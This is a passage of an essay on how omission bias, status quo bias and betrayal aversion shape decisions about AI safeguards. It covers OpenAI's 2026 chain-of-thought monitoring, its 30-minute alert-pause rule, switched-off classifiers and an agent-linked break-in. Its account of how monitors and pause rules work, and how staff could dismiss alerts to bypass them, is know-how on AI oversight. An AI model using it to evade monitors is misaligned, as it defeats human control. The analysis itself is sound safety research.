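Some philosophers would say it is not a mistake to give more weight to harm one causes than to harm one fails to prevent. People seem to have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be rescued. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, even though more people die if the surgeon does nothing. Without some such distinction, nobody would have much say over their own body when others could make better use of it.

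Spranca and colleagues reply that this case rests on intuitions about examples, and that philosophers' intuitions may be biased too. This reply is not decisive, because the view that only consequences matter must also rest on intuitions somewhere. Spranca and colleagues also cite the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argues that it is difficult to say what separates acts from omissions, and that the differences one can identify have no moral importance. One such difference is that there are usually many more ways of not doing something than of doing it.

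Even if doing harm is worse than allowing it, it doesn't follow that someone choosing on behalf of the people at risk should refuse a safeguard. Ritov and Baron imagine a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, where chance picks the victims from the same population either way. Each member is twice as likely to die if the decision-maker does nothing, so every member would want the decision-maker to act. A healthy patient whom a surgeon would kill for his organs has no such reason to agree. The claim against being harmed belongs to the people at risk, so it is strange to use it to justify doubling their risk against their wishes.

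Many of the students in the first vaccine experiment seem to have cared about who would die. When Ritov and Baron told them that the side effects would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the flu, 47% accepted the maximum of nine deaths, compared with 9% in the ordinary case. This fits the philosophers' distinction, since the vaccine would no longer kill anyone who would have lived. But a parent can't know in advance whether their child would die of the flu, and the child's chance of dying is the same in both cases.

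The argument from what people would want is weaker when a safeguard moves risk from one group to another. If an automatic shutdown protects banks from fraud but occasionally stops the software a hospital relies on, the patients may have good reason to object even if total harm falls. A customer could also reasonably object to a compulsory shutdown mechanism, much as some students objected to forcing parents to accept a vaccine that might kill their child.

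### Developers, customers and regulators

Omission bias explains a missing AI safeguard only if the person deciding sees leaving it out as doing nothing, believes the safeguard would reduce harm overall, and refuses because installing it would make them responsible for some of the harm.

Direct evidence about the people who make these decisions is hard to find. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, argue that human biases could distort the decisions of AI developers and policymakers. They reason from general psychology and suggest studies to test their predictions.

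The term "omission" poorly describes a developer's choice to launch an AI system without a safeguard. In the vaccine studies, the disease occurs naturally, and some people excuse an omission on the grounds that the harm would have happened even if they had not been there. A developer can't say this about harm from its own AI system, which would not exist without the developer. Launching the system without a monitor is as much an act as launching it with one. Baron and Ritov describe earlier experiments in which people lost their preference for the status quo when both options required action, so omission bias should have little effect on a decision made at launch.

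Companies often decide whether to monitor a system separately from whether to deploy it. By the time somebody proposes adding a monitor, the system may have been running for months, and leaving it alone can feel like doing nothing. In its July 2026 cyber tests, OpenAI switched off the classifiers and failed to extend its chain-of-thought monitoring to the tests. Omission bias is one possible explanation for the missing monitoring, but it cannot explain switching off the classifiers, which was an act.

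A customer who receives a product with the safeguard off and leaves it off has made an omission, while one who receives it on and turns it off has acted, though both end up with the same protection. Omission bias therefore predicts that customers will tend to keep whichever setting they receive. Status quo bias predicts the same, so the two are hard to separate in ordinary use.

Customers who bear both risks themselves, as they often do, have no moral reason to prefer omission, but they may prefer it anyway. When participants in Spranca and colleagues' experiment imagined themselves as the patient, they rated doing nothing an average of 14 points higher than treatment on a scale from −100 to 100, even though each option was the riskier one equally often.

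The term "omission bias" fits regulators best, since they did not build or release the system. Ritov and Baron mention a 1972 argument against seeding hurricanes (treating clouds to weaken the storm). Seeding might reduce the total damage, but it would harm different people, and the officials would be responsible for their losses. A regulator that requires shutdown mechanisms would be in a similar position if one of them misfired and stopped a hospital's software.

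However, a regulator's job may also encourage action. Ritov and Baron note that people can be biased towards action when the decision-maker is in a position of responsibility. The US government acted in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. That is only one decision, about an unusually powerful model, but it is a reason not to assume that regulators always prefer to do nothing.

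### Regret after an incident

People usually expect to regret a bad result more if it came from acting than from doing nothing. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found in 2002 that after an earlier bad outcome, people instead expect someone who fails to act to feel more regret. Jamison and colleagues also found more expected regret for omissions, but their stories are about people who want to cause harm, so participants may have imagined that John, a character in one story, regretted not doing more to win.

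If the reversal applies to AI, companies that hesitated to install a monitor should become much more willing after an incident. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits this prediction. It resumed its cyber tests two days after the alert of July 5, but adopted strict controls after the break-in at Hugging Face. It would probably have adopted them without any fear of regret, though, because the break-in was strong evidence that the danger was greater than it had thought.

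The two explanations make different predictions about what a company will do after a costly false stop. Doing nothing then means leaving the mechanism in place, so fear of regret would favour removing it. A company that looked only at the figures would keep the mechanism if the number of false stops was about what it had expected at installation. An incident therefore makes people more willing to change something, which may mean removing a safeguard rather than adding one.

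What people learn after a decision also affects how they judge it. *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) reports that, in a scenario about changing a production process, people thought better of changing it than of leaving it alone when they did not know the result. They thought worse of the change once they learned that the rejected option would have turned out even better.

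Safeguards could be at a disadvantage because the losses they cause are easier to estimate than the losses they prevent. After a false stop, a company can tell roughly what it would have earned if the system had kept running, but after an incident without a monitor, it has to guess whether a monitor would have caught the problem and whether anyone would have responded in time. OpenAI tried to answer the first question by estimating when its current monitoring would have raised the alarm. Such estimates may make a safeguard's benefits easier to picture, if people believe them.

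### Language models as advisers

Managers can now ask a language model whether to install a safeguard, but the model may also have an omission bias. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) that models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. Lee, Song and colleagues built a larger test in *OMIT the Action* (2026), noting that the earlier test used only 13 pairs of scenarios and a few families of models.

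Lee and colleagues describe each situation in two versions, where doing nothing leads to opposite results. In one example, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer humanely only if the driver asks, and in the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. The answers consistent with ending the deer's suffering are "yes" to asking the friend and "no" to stopping the friend, and the answers consistent with not killing it are the reverse. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the model has chosen inaction regardless of what happens to the deer. They count two "yes" answers as action bias.

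They tested eight models on 218 such pairs.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

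The larger model did better in each of the three families where Lee and colleagues tested two sizes. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias, but its answers contradicted each other more often than Llama 3.1 70B's because it so often recommended acting in both versions.

These rates overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five different kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from all 657 usable ones. Inaction also always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would appear to have an omission bias.

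None of the eight is among the strongest models available now. Lee and colleagues also tested five frontier models, and all five showed more omission bias on the chosen dilemmas than on random ones, so the bias persists to some degree in newer models.

Omission bias fell on average when prompts had a model reason before answering or first state a relevant moral principle, although action bias rose somewhat. It increased when the model gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, or had to imagine the reversed version of the situation for itself. A manager who wants advice about a monitor would do better to ask the model in one conversation whether to install it, and in a separate one whether to remove it if it were already running. If the answer is "no" both times, the advice depends on the starting point and is little help in judging whether the monitor is worth having.

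## Preference for the status quo and the power of defaults

A manager who would neither install a monitor nor remove the same monitor if it were already running may dislike acting, or may have status quo bias, a preference for the present state of affairs because it is the present one. The two are easy to confuse because keeping things as they are usually takes no action. Telling them apart requires a case in which things will change unless somebody acts.

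| | Without acting | By acting |
|---|---|---|
| Keep things as they are | Leave a running monitor on | Renew a monitor that is about to lapse |
| Change things | Let the monitor lapse | Install a monitor, or switch one off |

Suppose a company's monitor will stop working on December 31 unless someone renews it. A manager with status quo bias would renew it, while one with omission bias would let it lapse. If the company has never had a monitor, both biases favour going without, so the lack of a monitor doesn't show which bias, if either, is responsible.

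### How strongly people stay with what they have

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a set of imaginary decisions. Some students saw a plain list of options, and others saw the same options with one described as the current arrangement. In one question, a highway safety commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. With four options and no existing budget, 18% of students chose to spend 70% on cars. That figure was 52% when the commission already spent 70% on cars, and 16% when it already used some other split.

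Most of the effects were smaller. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that if two options are equally popular on a plain list, 59% of people will choose whichever one is the status quo. With four equally popular options, the status quo would get 38.5% instead of 25%.

Students also considered a move between an older office building and a newer, more convenient one, with all expenses paid. Those whose firm was in the older building would pay, on average, about 10% of the new rent for the improvement. Those whose firm was already in the newer building wanted a 22% rent cut to go back. The difference between the buildings was worth about twice as much to students who already had the better one.

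Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated the safety budget question and a question about car colours with 311 Americans. They then put both questions to another 316, along with questions about investments and job offers. The bias was strongest for the safety budget. It also appeared for investments and jobs, though the differences for some individual options could have been chance, and there was little sign of it for car colours. A decision about an AI monitor is more like the safety budget decision, since its results are uncertain and somebody presumably chose the present arrangement. Applying the findings to AI monitors is still an inference from a questionnaire whose respondents had not lived with the status quo and had nothing to lose.

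People also tend to keep what they have when making real choices, but not always because of bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that fewer than 4% of Harvard employees changed their health plan each year between 1985 and 1987. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of recent joiners. But leaving that plan could mean giving up one's doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that kept the free choice of doctors, 466 members moved to it within a year. Some of the apparent inertia was therefore a sensible reluctance to lose something valuable. A company that turns down an unfamiliar monitor might similarly accept a stronger version of one it already uses.

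### Pulling the two biases apart

Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, suspected that much of the preference for the status quo was really a preference for doing nothing. In one of their experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of options, such as two ways of repaying a student loan. Ritov and Baron separately varied which option was the current one and which would result from doing nothing.

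About three-quarters of the time, people chose the same option regardless of which one required action or which one was the status quo. When changing which option required action did alter their choice, 72% of the switches were towards inaction. When changing the status quo altered it, only 51% were towards the status quo, as expected by chance.

Another 25 people learned that a current arrangement would change unless they objected. When the change would replace the option they had earlier preferred, they let it happen 27% of the time. When it would bring in that option, they objected only 10% of the time. If managers behave the same way, some monitors with an expiry date will lapse even though the managers would rather keep them.

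These were small experiments about loans, library rules and restaurant vouchers, and Ritov and Baron acknowledge that people may grow attached to arrangements they have lived with. Some status quo bias also remained when both options required pressing a key. In that case 62% of changed answers favoured the current option, an exception to the pair's later statement that the preference disappeared when both options required action. Even so, much of the reluctance that people attribute to status quo bias is probably omission bias.

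### Why people stay put

Loss aversion, the tendency to count a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, can lead someone to reject a safeguard they don't have but keep the same safeguard if they already have it. The hypothetical shutdown mechanism described earlier prevents $60m of expected losses a year and costs $37m, including the harm it causes. A manager who counts losses double would compare a gain of $60m with costs that feel like $74m, and would not install it. If the company already had the mechanism, removing it would save $37m but give up protection that now feels worth $120m, so the manager would keep it. A manager who instead gives triple weight to harm from the safeguard would refuse to install the mechanism and would also remove an existing one.

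Loss aversion can't fully explain status quo bias, since Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias in questions that did not describe the options as gains or losses. Ritov and Baron think loss aversion can explain their results only if people measure losses against what would happen if they did nothing.

Switching can also take money and effort. A company that adds a monitor has to connect it to its agents, train staff to answer alerts and adjust it to produce fewer false alarms. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions mostly ruled out such expense or effort, but participants may have imagined it anyway. Xiao and colleagues suggest that car colours produced so little bias partly because a buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer.

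Uncertainty can make it reasonable to stick with the status quo even when switching takes no money or effort. Someone who has found a reliable brand of car may sensibly buy it again, because another brand might be worse. This reasoning is weaker for an AI company whose agents have run for a year without a monitor and without a disaster, because one such year is very weak evidence about rare disasters. A year without a disaster has a 99% probability if the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, and a 99.9% probability if the chance is 0.1%, so it barely helps tell the two apart. A year of experience is much more informative about false alarms, which are common enough to count. Experience is therefore a better reason to keep a monitor that has raised few false alarms than to keep operating without one.

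People may also believe that present arrangements have survived for a reason. Samuelson and Zeckhauser accept that a student could reasonably assume somebody had chosen the existing safety budget with care. Whether this is a good argument depends on whether anybody did. If OpenAI left chain-of-thought monitoring off its research workloads out of habit and not by decision, the survival of that gap was no evidence that it was wise. As Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out, people outside a laboratory may not notice that they have a choice to make. (A committee can also leave things unchanged because of its voting rules, even if none of its members is biased.)

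### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a way to expose status quo bias in an argument. Some people think making humans more intelligent would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether making humans less intelligent would be good. Anyone who says no must think the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord think these people owe an explanation, and may fairly be suspected of status quo bias if they have none.

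The test is easy to apply to a safeguard that comes in degrees. If a company monitors 40% of its AI workloads and refuses to monitor 50%, one can ask whether it would prefer 30%. If not, it should be able to explain what is special about 40%.

For a single monitor that is either present or absent, the question changes slightly to whether the people who refuse to add it would remove it if it were already there. Refusing both to add it and to remove it is harder to defend than keeping coverage at 40%. The best level of coverage could happen to be 40%, but having the monitor can't be both better and worse than not having it, unless something else differs between the two situations.

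Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of California electricity customers that comes close to this test. Customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred their own combination and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable service at a higher price. Some of the second group may have adapted to power cuts and so valued reliability less, but it would be surprising if this explained such a large difference.

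Also asking about a monitor that is about to lapse can distinguish more of the possible motives. The table assumes a monitor that is cheap to install and, on the figures, slightly better than having none.

| Main motive | Install it? | Switch it off if it is running? | Renew it if it is about to lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | No | No | Yes |
| Omission bias | No | No | No |
| High harm weight, or a belief that it does more harm than good | No | Yes | No |

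### Replies to the test

Bostrom and Ord think people can prefer the status quo without being biased. For example, the ratio of heart size to body size may be close to its best value, because evolution has had a long time to adjust it. Engineers who have spent months adjusting a classifier's threshold using records of its misses and false alarms can defend their present setting in a similar way, but a company has no such defence for monitoring some teams and not others because of the order in which they started using AI.

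The cost of changing can also make it reasonable to keep a safeguard that would not be worth installing. Suppose a monitor costs a company $30m to install and then brings a net benefit of $5m a year for five years. The company would be right not to install it, since the benefits total only $25m, but it would also be right to keep the monitor if it were already there.

Bostrom and Ord designed an extended version of the test, the double reversal test, to address this reply. In their example, poison in the water supply threatens to reduce everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy offsets the damage. When the poison later disappears, people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

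For a monitor, the equivalent would be a new hacking technique that makes a company's agents more dangerous. The company installs a monitor in response, and a few months later the developer fixes the weakness. If the company would still keep the monitor, it seems to think the monitor is worth having at the original level of danger. But this version doesn't fully remove the problem of cost. The company paid for installation during the emergency, so keeping the monitor afterward doesn't show that it should have bought one without the emergency.

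People may also know more about a monitor that is already running. After a year, a company knows roughly how often its monitor raises false alarms, while a new one might turn out to be far worse. Bostrom and Ord respond to such arguments from risk by saying that a change can also bring unexpected benefits, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. They are right, but a trial period could still be better than either refusing the new monitor or adopting it everywhere. Removing a monitor can also be more dangerous than never having had one, if staff have dropped other precautions because they rely on it.

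Bostrom and Ord mostly set aside moral rules that do not depend on consequences. Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it could refuse both to install a monitor and to switch it off, without valuing the status quo for its own sake. The test shows that the starting point affects this person's answer, and the person then has to say whether it should.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

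Because people tend to leave things as they are, one can sometimes increase protection by changing the default, which is what happens if nobody decides otherwise. OpenAI moved in this direction in August 2026 with a rule for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. As OpenAI describes it, the process works as follows:

1. When a monitor finds worrying activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
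2. The most serious alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment.
3. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is building a system that will terminate an evaluation if nobody answers the page within a short time.

The new rule shifts the burden of proof from the people who want to stop a run to the people who want it to continue, who must show that nothing is wrong. A rule like it would have called for a pause after the alert of June 27, when on-call staff let a test continue, because the suspicious activity had really taken place. However, staff could get around the rule by treating any activity they can explain as a false alarm.

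Whether this burden of proof is reasonable depends on the stakes. If a pause costs $2m and ignoring a real danger would cost $100m, pausing is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 2% chance of being real, so staff would be right to demand near-certainty that it is false before letting the run continue. If ignoring the danger would cost only $4m, they should pause only when the alert is more likely than not to be real.

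The rule also makes false alarms more expensive, because one that staff can't resolve now stops the work, whereas before it might only have taken up their time. Suppose a company has 100 such pages a year, of which 95 are false. If staff clear 90% of the false ones in time, the company will needlessly pause nine or ten activities, which costs about $19m at $2m each. If they clear only 70%, the cost rises to $57m. The company can reduce this cost by investigating faster. It can also do so by making its monitors less sensitive or dismissing alerts too readily, but either would weaken the protection. To judge how well the rule works, one would need to know how many pages led to a pause, how many of those alerts were real, and how many dismissed alerts later turned out to be real.

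A pause may also last longer than the original doubt, because the stopped state becomes the new status quo. OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in the summer did not result from the 30-minute rule, but it shows how this can happen. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, the largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards while OpenAI gathered more evidence of alignment. This may well have been wise. OpenAI plans to decide who can approve a restart after an incident, which matters as much as who can order a pause.

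The 30-minute rule doesn't yet change the default in the strict sense. Forlini reports that the procedures call for an immediate pause when staff can't clear an alert, but a person still has to carry it out. If everyone is asleep, the activity continues. Automatic termination would reverse the default, stopping a run unless somebody acted to save it. Ritov and Baron's experiments suggest this would make a considerable difference, since their participants were more attached to inaction than to the status quo.

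### Defaults elsewhere

Evidence from car insurance suggests that defaults can have a large effect even when money is at stake. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where drivers could choose between a full right to sue after an accident and a limited right at a lower price. 75% of drivers kept the full right in Pennsylvania, where it was the default, but only 20% paid extra for it in New Jersey, where the limited right was the default. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, so the default may not explain the entire gap.

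Unlike drivers filling in a form, the engineers who answer OpenAI's pages know they are making a decision, and they may have colleagues who badly want a run to continue. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the status quo had less influence on people with strong preferences, and that the least popular options gained the most from being the status quo. By their estimates, if 10% of people would choose to pause from a list with no status quo option, about 8% would do so when continuing was the status quo and about 25% when pausing was. These figures come from students answering questionnaires, so they can't predict what engineers will do, but they suggest that a default alone would leave many people choosing to continue. The requirement to prove an alert false may therefore matter more than calling a pause the default.

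A default can also favour a bad option. If a company ships a badly designed monitor switched on, many customers will probably keep it despite the harm it does. Ritov and Baron suggest requiring a decision either way, so that neither option gains from inaction. They think laws that expire unless renewed may go too far against the status quo. An AI company could follow their advice by making managers record once a year whether to keep or remove each monitor. If the company is fairly sure that monitoring is worthwhile, it could instead make exemptions expire, so that a research team that forgot to renew its exemption would have its work monitored again.

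## Harm caused by the thing meant to protect

A manager may accept the figures for a monitor, have no attachment to the current arrangement and no objection to acting, and still reject the monitor because it might cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Betrayal aversion is a particular dislike of harm caused by the person or thing trusted to prevent it. Most people think it is worse for a security guard to rob a shop than for a stranger to rob it. Some people feel much the same about an airbag that kills a driver, or a software update that breaks the computer it was meant to secure.

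"Betrayal" is a slightly odd word for harm caused by an airbag, because an airbag has no intentions. Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015) note in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* that researchers disagree about whether betrayal requires intent. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, who began the research on safety products in 2003, think it doesn't. People trust an airbag even though it can't promise anything, and they can feel betrayed when it hurts them.

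### Two cars and two airbags

In Koehler and Gershoff's 2003 experiment, people chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of one car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the other had a 1% chance of dying from the crash, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would deploy with enough force to kill them. More than two-thirds of participants chose the car with the 2% risk.

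Koehler and Gershoff also asked people about vaccines and smoke alarms. According to The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011), most people chose a flat with a 2% chance of dying in a night-time fire over one with a 1.01% chance, because the safer flat's alarm had wiring that occasionally started fires.

When Koehler and Gershoff offered a plain choice between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, with no mention of a dangerous airbag, people chose the lower risk, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain these choices. Omission bias doesn't explain them either, because picking either car is an act and neither car is the status quo. Nor does ordinary risk aversion, which makes people accept a lower expected gain in return for more certainty. A driver in this experiment either lives or dies, so anyone who cares only about survival, whether cautious or reckless, should choose the car that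 offers the better chance of living.

In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 drivers of the more dangerous car would die, compared with 101 drivers of the safer one, including one killed by the airbag. People who chose the more dangerous car were in effect accepting 99 more deaths to avoid that one. Someone refuses the safer car only if they count a death caused by the airbag as more than 100 times as bad as a death caused by the crash, because 1% + w × 0.01% is greater than 2% only when w, the harm weight, is above 100.

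The students in Ritov and Baron's vaccine experiments had average weights of about 1.3 to 3.1, so it is surprising that most people here were above 100. One difference is that refusing the vaccine left a child with no protection, whereas both cars had airbags. People may also have been rejecting any chance of death by airbag. The figure of 100 would then come from the researchers' choice of 0.01% for the airbag risk, not from how people trade one kind of death for another. If the airbag risk had been 0.001%, the same refusals would have implied a weight above 1,000.

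How a developer should make a safeguard more acceptable depends on which of these is right. If people's dislike is proportional to the risk, the developer can overcome it by making harmful malfunctions rarer. For example, a company that gave 100 times as much weight to disasters caused by the hypothetical shutdown mechanism would install it if it caused one about every 36,000 years, instead of every 2,000. If the mere possibility puts people off, even that improvement would do little to change their minds, and the developer would do better to change the way the safeguard fails.

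### What weakens the reaction

In *Safety First?*, Gershoff and Koehler (2011) ran five more studies on what makes people less averse to a safeguard that can itself cause harm. *Time* reports that the groups ranged from 120 to 246 people.

One of the studies kept the two cars and their probabilities but varied the cause of the extra 0.01% chance of death. Some participants learned that the force of the airbag might kill them, and others that the airbag might fail to open. The aversion was weaker in the second group, although the driver was just as likely to die.

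An airbag that doesn't open is a miss, while one that kills by its force produces safeguard-caused harm. If people react to AI monitors as they do to airbags, which is an inference, they will put up with a monitor that overlooks attacks more readily than one that does damage, even when the expected losses are equal. This could reward developers for making monitors that rarely trigger. Customers would suffer more attacks and fewer needless stops, and might like the product better while being less safe. (The preference resembles omission bias, but what matters here is whether the airbag acts, not whether the buyer does.)

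Another study showed some participants graphs of the risk of death with each airbag. The graphs made people less likely to reject the safer car, though some aversion remained when the airbag could kill by its force. Pictures also reduced concern about a real vaccine's side effects in an experiment with about 1,050 people, according to *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects*. Some participants had to scroll through a million dots, only one of them red, to see how rare a side effect was.

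A developer could draw the same kind of picture for a monitor's false alarms. An accurate picture of the disasters a shutdown mechanism might cause would be harder to draw, because nobody knows how likely they are.

People were also more likely to pick the safer car when choosing for someone else. Managers who approve a monitor are usually protecting customers or an employer, so they may be less betrayal-averse at work than about their own car. However, Time also suggests that betrayal aversion helps explain why parents refuse vaccines for their children, even though they too are choosing for someone else. Perhaps parents feel a child's risk as their own. If so, the result may apply mainly to choices for people the chooser is less attached to.

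In the remaining studies, positive imagery reduced the aversion, and people who scored high on a test of intuitive thinking were the most likely to avoid the safer product. Gershoff and Koehler conclude that emotion drives much of the reaction, and the results fit that explanation well. However, pleasant pictures could sell a bad safeguard as easily as a good one.

### Who is behind the risk

Participants in the airbag studies made hypothetical choices about cars. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) also used hypothetical situations, but about a decision many people were facing at the time. The researchers registered their plan in advance and surveyed 888 people in the United States in March 2021. They wanted to separate reluctance to risk betrayal from other reasons for refusing a vaccine, and varied the source of the possible betrayal.

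Over a third of the participants were betrayal-averse. Acceptance of the vaccine fell by between 8% and 26%, depending on the source of the risk, and fell most when the source was scientists or the government. These effects are large, but much smaller than the effect found with cars, where two-thirds of people chose the more dangerous one.

If the result carries over to AI, people could resist the same shutdown mechanism more or less strongly depending on who backs it. A mechanism that a government required and a laboratory's scientists designed would combine the two sources that put people off most. Trust in government and scientists was politically contentious in the United States during the pandemic, so the size of the effect may not carry over even if its direction does.

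Existing questionnaires on vaccine hesitancy did not detect betrayal aversion, and an otherwise effective message did not reduce it. A company that surveyed its customers about their general attitude to AI safeguards could therefore miss this objection and offer reassurance that works only on other doubts.

### When another person decides

Economists have measured betrayal aversion with real-money games in which one player can trust another. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran such games with 833 people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States (*Betrayal Aversion*, 2008).

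In an experiment by Bohnet and colleagues, the first player could take a safe 10 points or take a risk. The risk led either to 15 points for each player or to 8 for the first and 22 for the second. In the trust game, the second player chose between these two results. In another version, chance determined the result, but the second player still received the points. The researchers asked each first player how likely the 15-point result would have to be before they would take the risk.

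Someone interested only in their own average winnings should accept any probability above 2/7, or about 29%, in both versions. People generally asked for a higher probability when another person made the decision, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six countries. Envy or generosity could not explain the difference, because the second player's payments were the same in both versions.

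The review *Trust Games and Beyond* describes a brain-imaging study in which people took the risk 63% of the time when a computer chose at random and 49% when a person had chosen, although men accounted for the difference. The review also cites contrary evidence from Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning, who compared a trust game with an equivalent lottery.

According to *What you don't know won't hurt you*, loss aversion may also have contributed to some of the earlier differences. The study kept the probability of betrayal fixed and varied whether investors could find out about it. Investors put in about a third less when they could find out. People were apparently willing to give up money to avoid learning that somebody had betrayed them.

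A needless shutdown is easier to notice than a data theft that a safeguard missed, so it may provoke more of this reaction. But the games suggest that people mind bad luck from a machine less than bad treatment by a person. An automated monitor that fails at random might therefore upset people less than a human reviewer who misuses what they read.

### How many people are betrayal-averse

Most of these experiments compare groups, so they don't show how many people have the aversion. Aimone and colleagues had 56 students play both a trust game and a version of it in which chance decided the outcome. The table shows the lowest probability of a good result that the students would accept.

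| Students | Share | Person decides | Chance decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal-averse | 44.6% | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| No difference | 23.2% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| The reverse | 32.1% | 42.8% | 63.3% |
| All | 100% | 53.5% | 49.4% |

Almost a third preferred to leave the result to a person, and the average difference was only about four percentage points. Twenty-five students leaned one way and 18 the other. If students were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least that uneven would happen more than a third of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people differ than that most are betrayal-averse.

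Aimone and colleagues found no significant relationship between betrayal aversion and risk aversion. This supports treating the two as separate, although a study of 56 people could easily miss a modest relationship. *Exploring neuroanatomy and neuropsychology in digital financial decision-making* reports that people with high betrayal aversion were more sensitive to punishment, so the trait may be related to a wider tendency to avoid unpleasant consequences.

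Betrayal aversion can also make people want more protection. Aimone and colleagues describe experiments in which managers often spent more on preventing subordinates from betraying them than the betrayals could have cost. Companies increasingly give AI agents work they used to give employees. A manager who trusts an agent like an employee might overpay for a monitor to watch it, while one who sees the agent as a tool and the monitor as the protector might refuse a monitor worth having. So betrayal aversion should make people reluctant to adopt a safeguard only when they trust it more than the system it guards.

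### Sunstein against Koehler and Gershoff

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that people who choose the more dangerous car are misapplying a moral rule of thumb: "Punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust." The rule works well for babysitters and security guards, because punishment discourages betrayal and a family that has lost trust in one babysitter may never be comfortable with another. But an airbag is a product, and Sunstein thinks people should choose it if and only if it lowers their total risk.

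Koehler and Gershoff replied that a death caused by an airbag does harm beyond the death itself. The victim's family may stop trusting car manufacturers and safety agencies, and other people may feel less safe in the world. If so, the total risk of death is too narrow a standard. They accepted that it would be unreasonable to avoid betrayal no matter what had to be given up, but thought it could be reasonable to give up something to avoid it.

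Sunstein replied that buyers would double their own risk of death to protect other people's trust only if they were perfectly altruistic. He also said the argument is circular, because an airbag death causes this additional distress only if people are already averse to betrayal.

The charge of circularity is too quick. Someone terrified of needles suffers from an injection only because of the fear, but the suffering is real, and a doctor has reason to take it into account. The answer about altruism is much stronger, because to justify choosing the more dangerous car, the distress and mistrust that follow one airbag death would have to be as bad as 99 other deaths, which also leave families grieving. Koehler and Gershoff's argument might justify a harm weight of 1.3 or even 2, but hardly one above 100.

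Sunstein expected people to make much the same choices for friends and relatives as for themselves, but in Koehler and Gershoff's 2011 studies, people choosing for someone else were less averse to safety devices that can cause harm. Koehler and Gershoff's defence doesn't predict this either. If an airbag death damages public trust, it does so whoever is in the car, and a considerate person choosing for somebody else should also count the distress that person would feel. The result fits better with a gut reaction that is strongest when people imagine the airbag killing them.

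The philosopher Paul Weirich doubted that people use Sunstein's rule. He argued that an airbag can't literally betray anyone, and that people accept anaesthesia during surgery despite its risks. But anaesthesia is mainly meant to prevent pain, so a patient who dies from it has not suffered the harm it was meant to prevent. The example is therefore weak evidence against betrayal aversion.

Another argument for the aversion comes from laboratory games, in which groups that included betrayal-averse people cooperated more and made more profitable exchanges, according to *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*. Aimone and colleagues give a likely reason, that people betray others less when they know it will hurt them. An AI monitor won't behave better to spare anyone's feelings, but its developer might test it more carefully if customers were known to abandon monitors that harm them. This gives customers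 as a group a reason to react strongly to such harm, but it gives a single customer little reason to go without a good monitor, because one refusal will hardly change what the developer does.

### Three monitors for a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses AI agents to schedule treatment and manage patient records. It expects unmonitored agents to cause $10m of harm a year by interrupting care or exposing records. It can buy one of three monitors, which cost the same to run. These figures are invented.

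| Monitor's main fault | Harm it fails to prevent | Harm it causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses more dangers | $4m | $0 | $4m |
| Wrongly stops the hospital's system | $2m | $2m | $4m |
| Leaks the records it reads | $2m | $2m | $4m |

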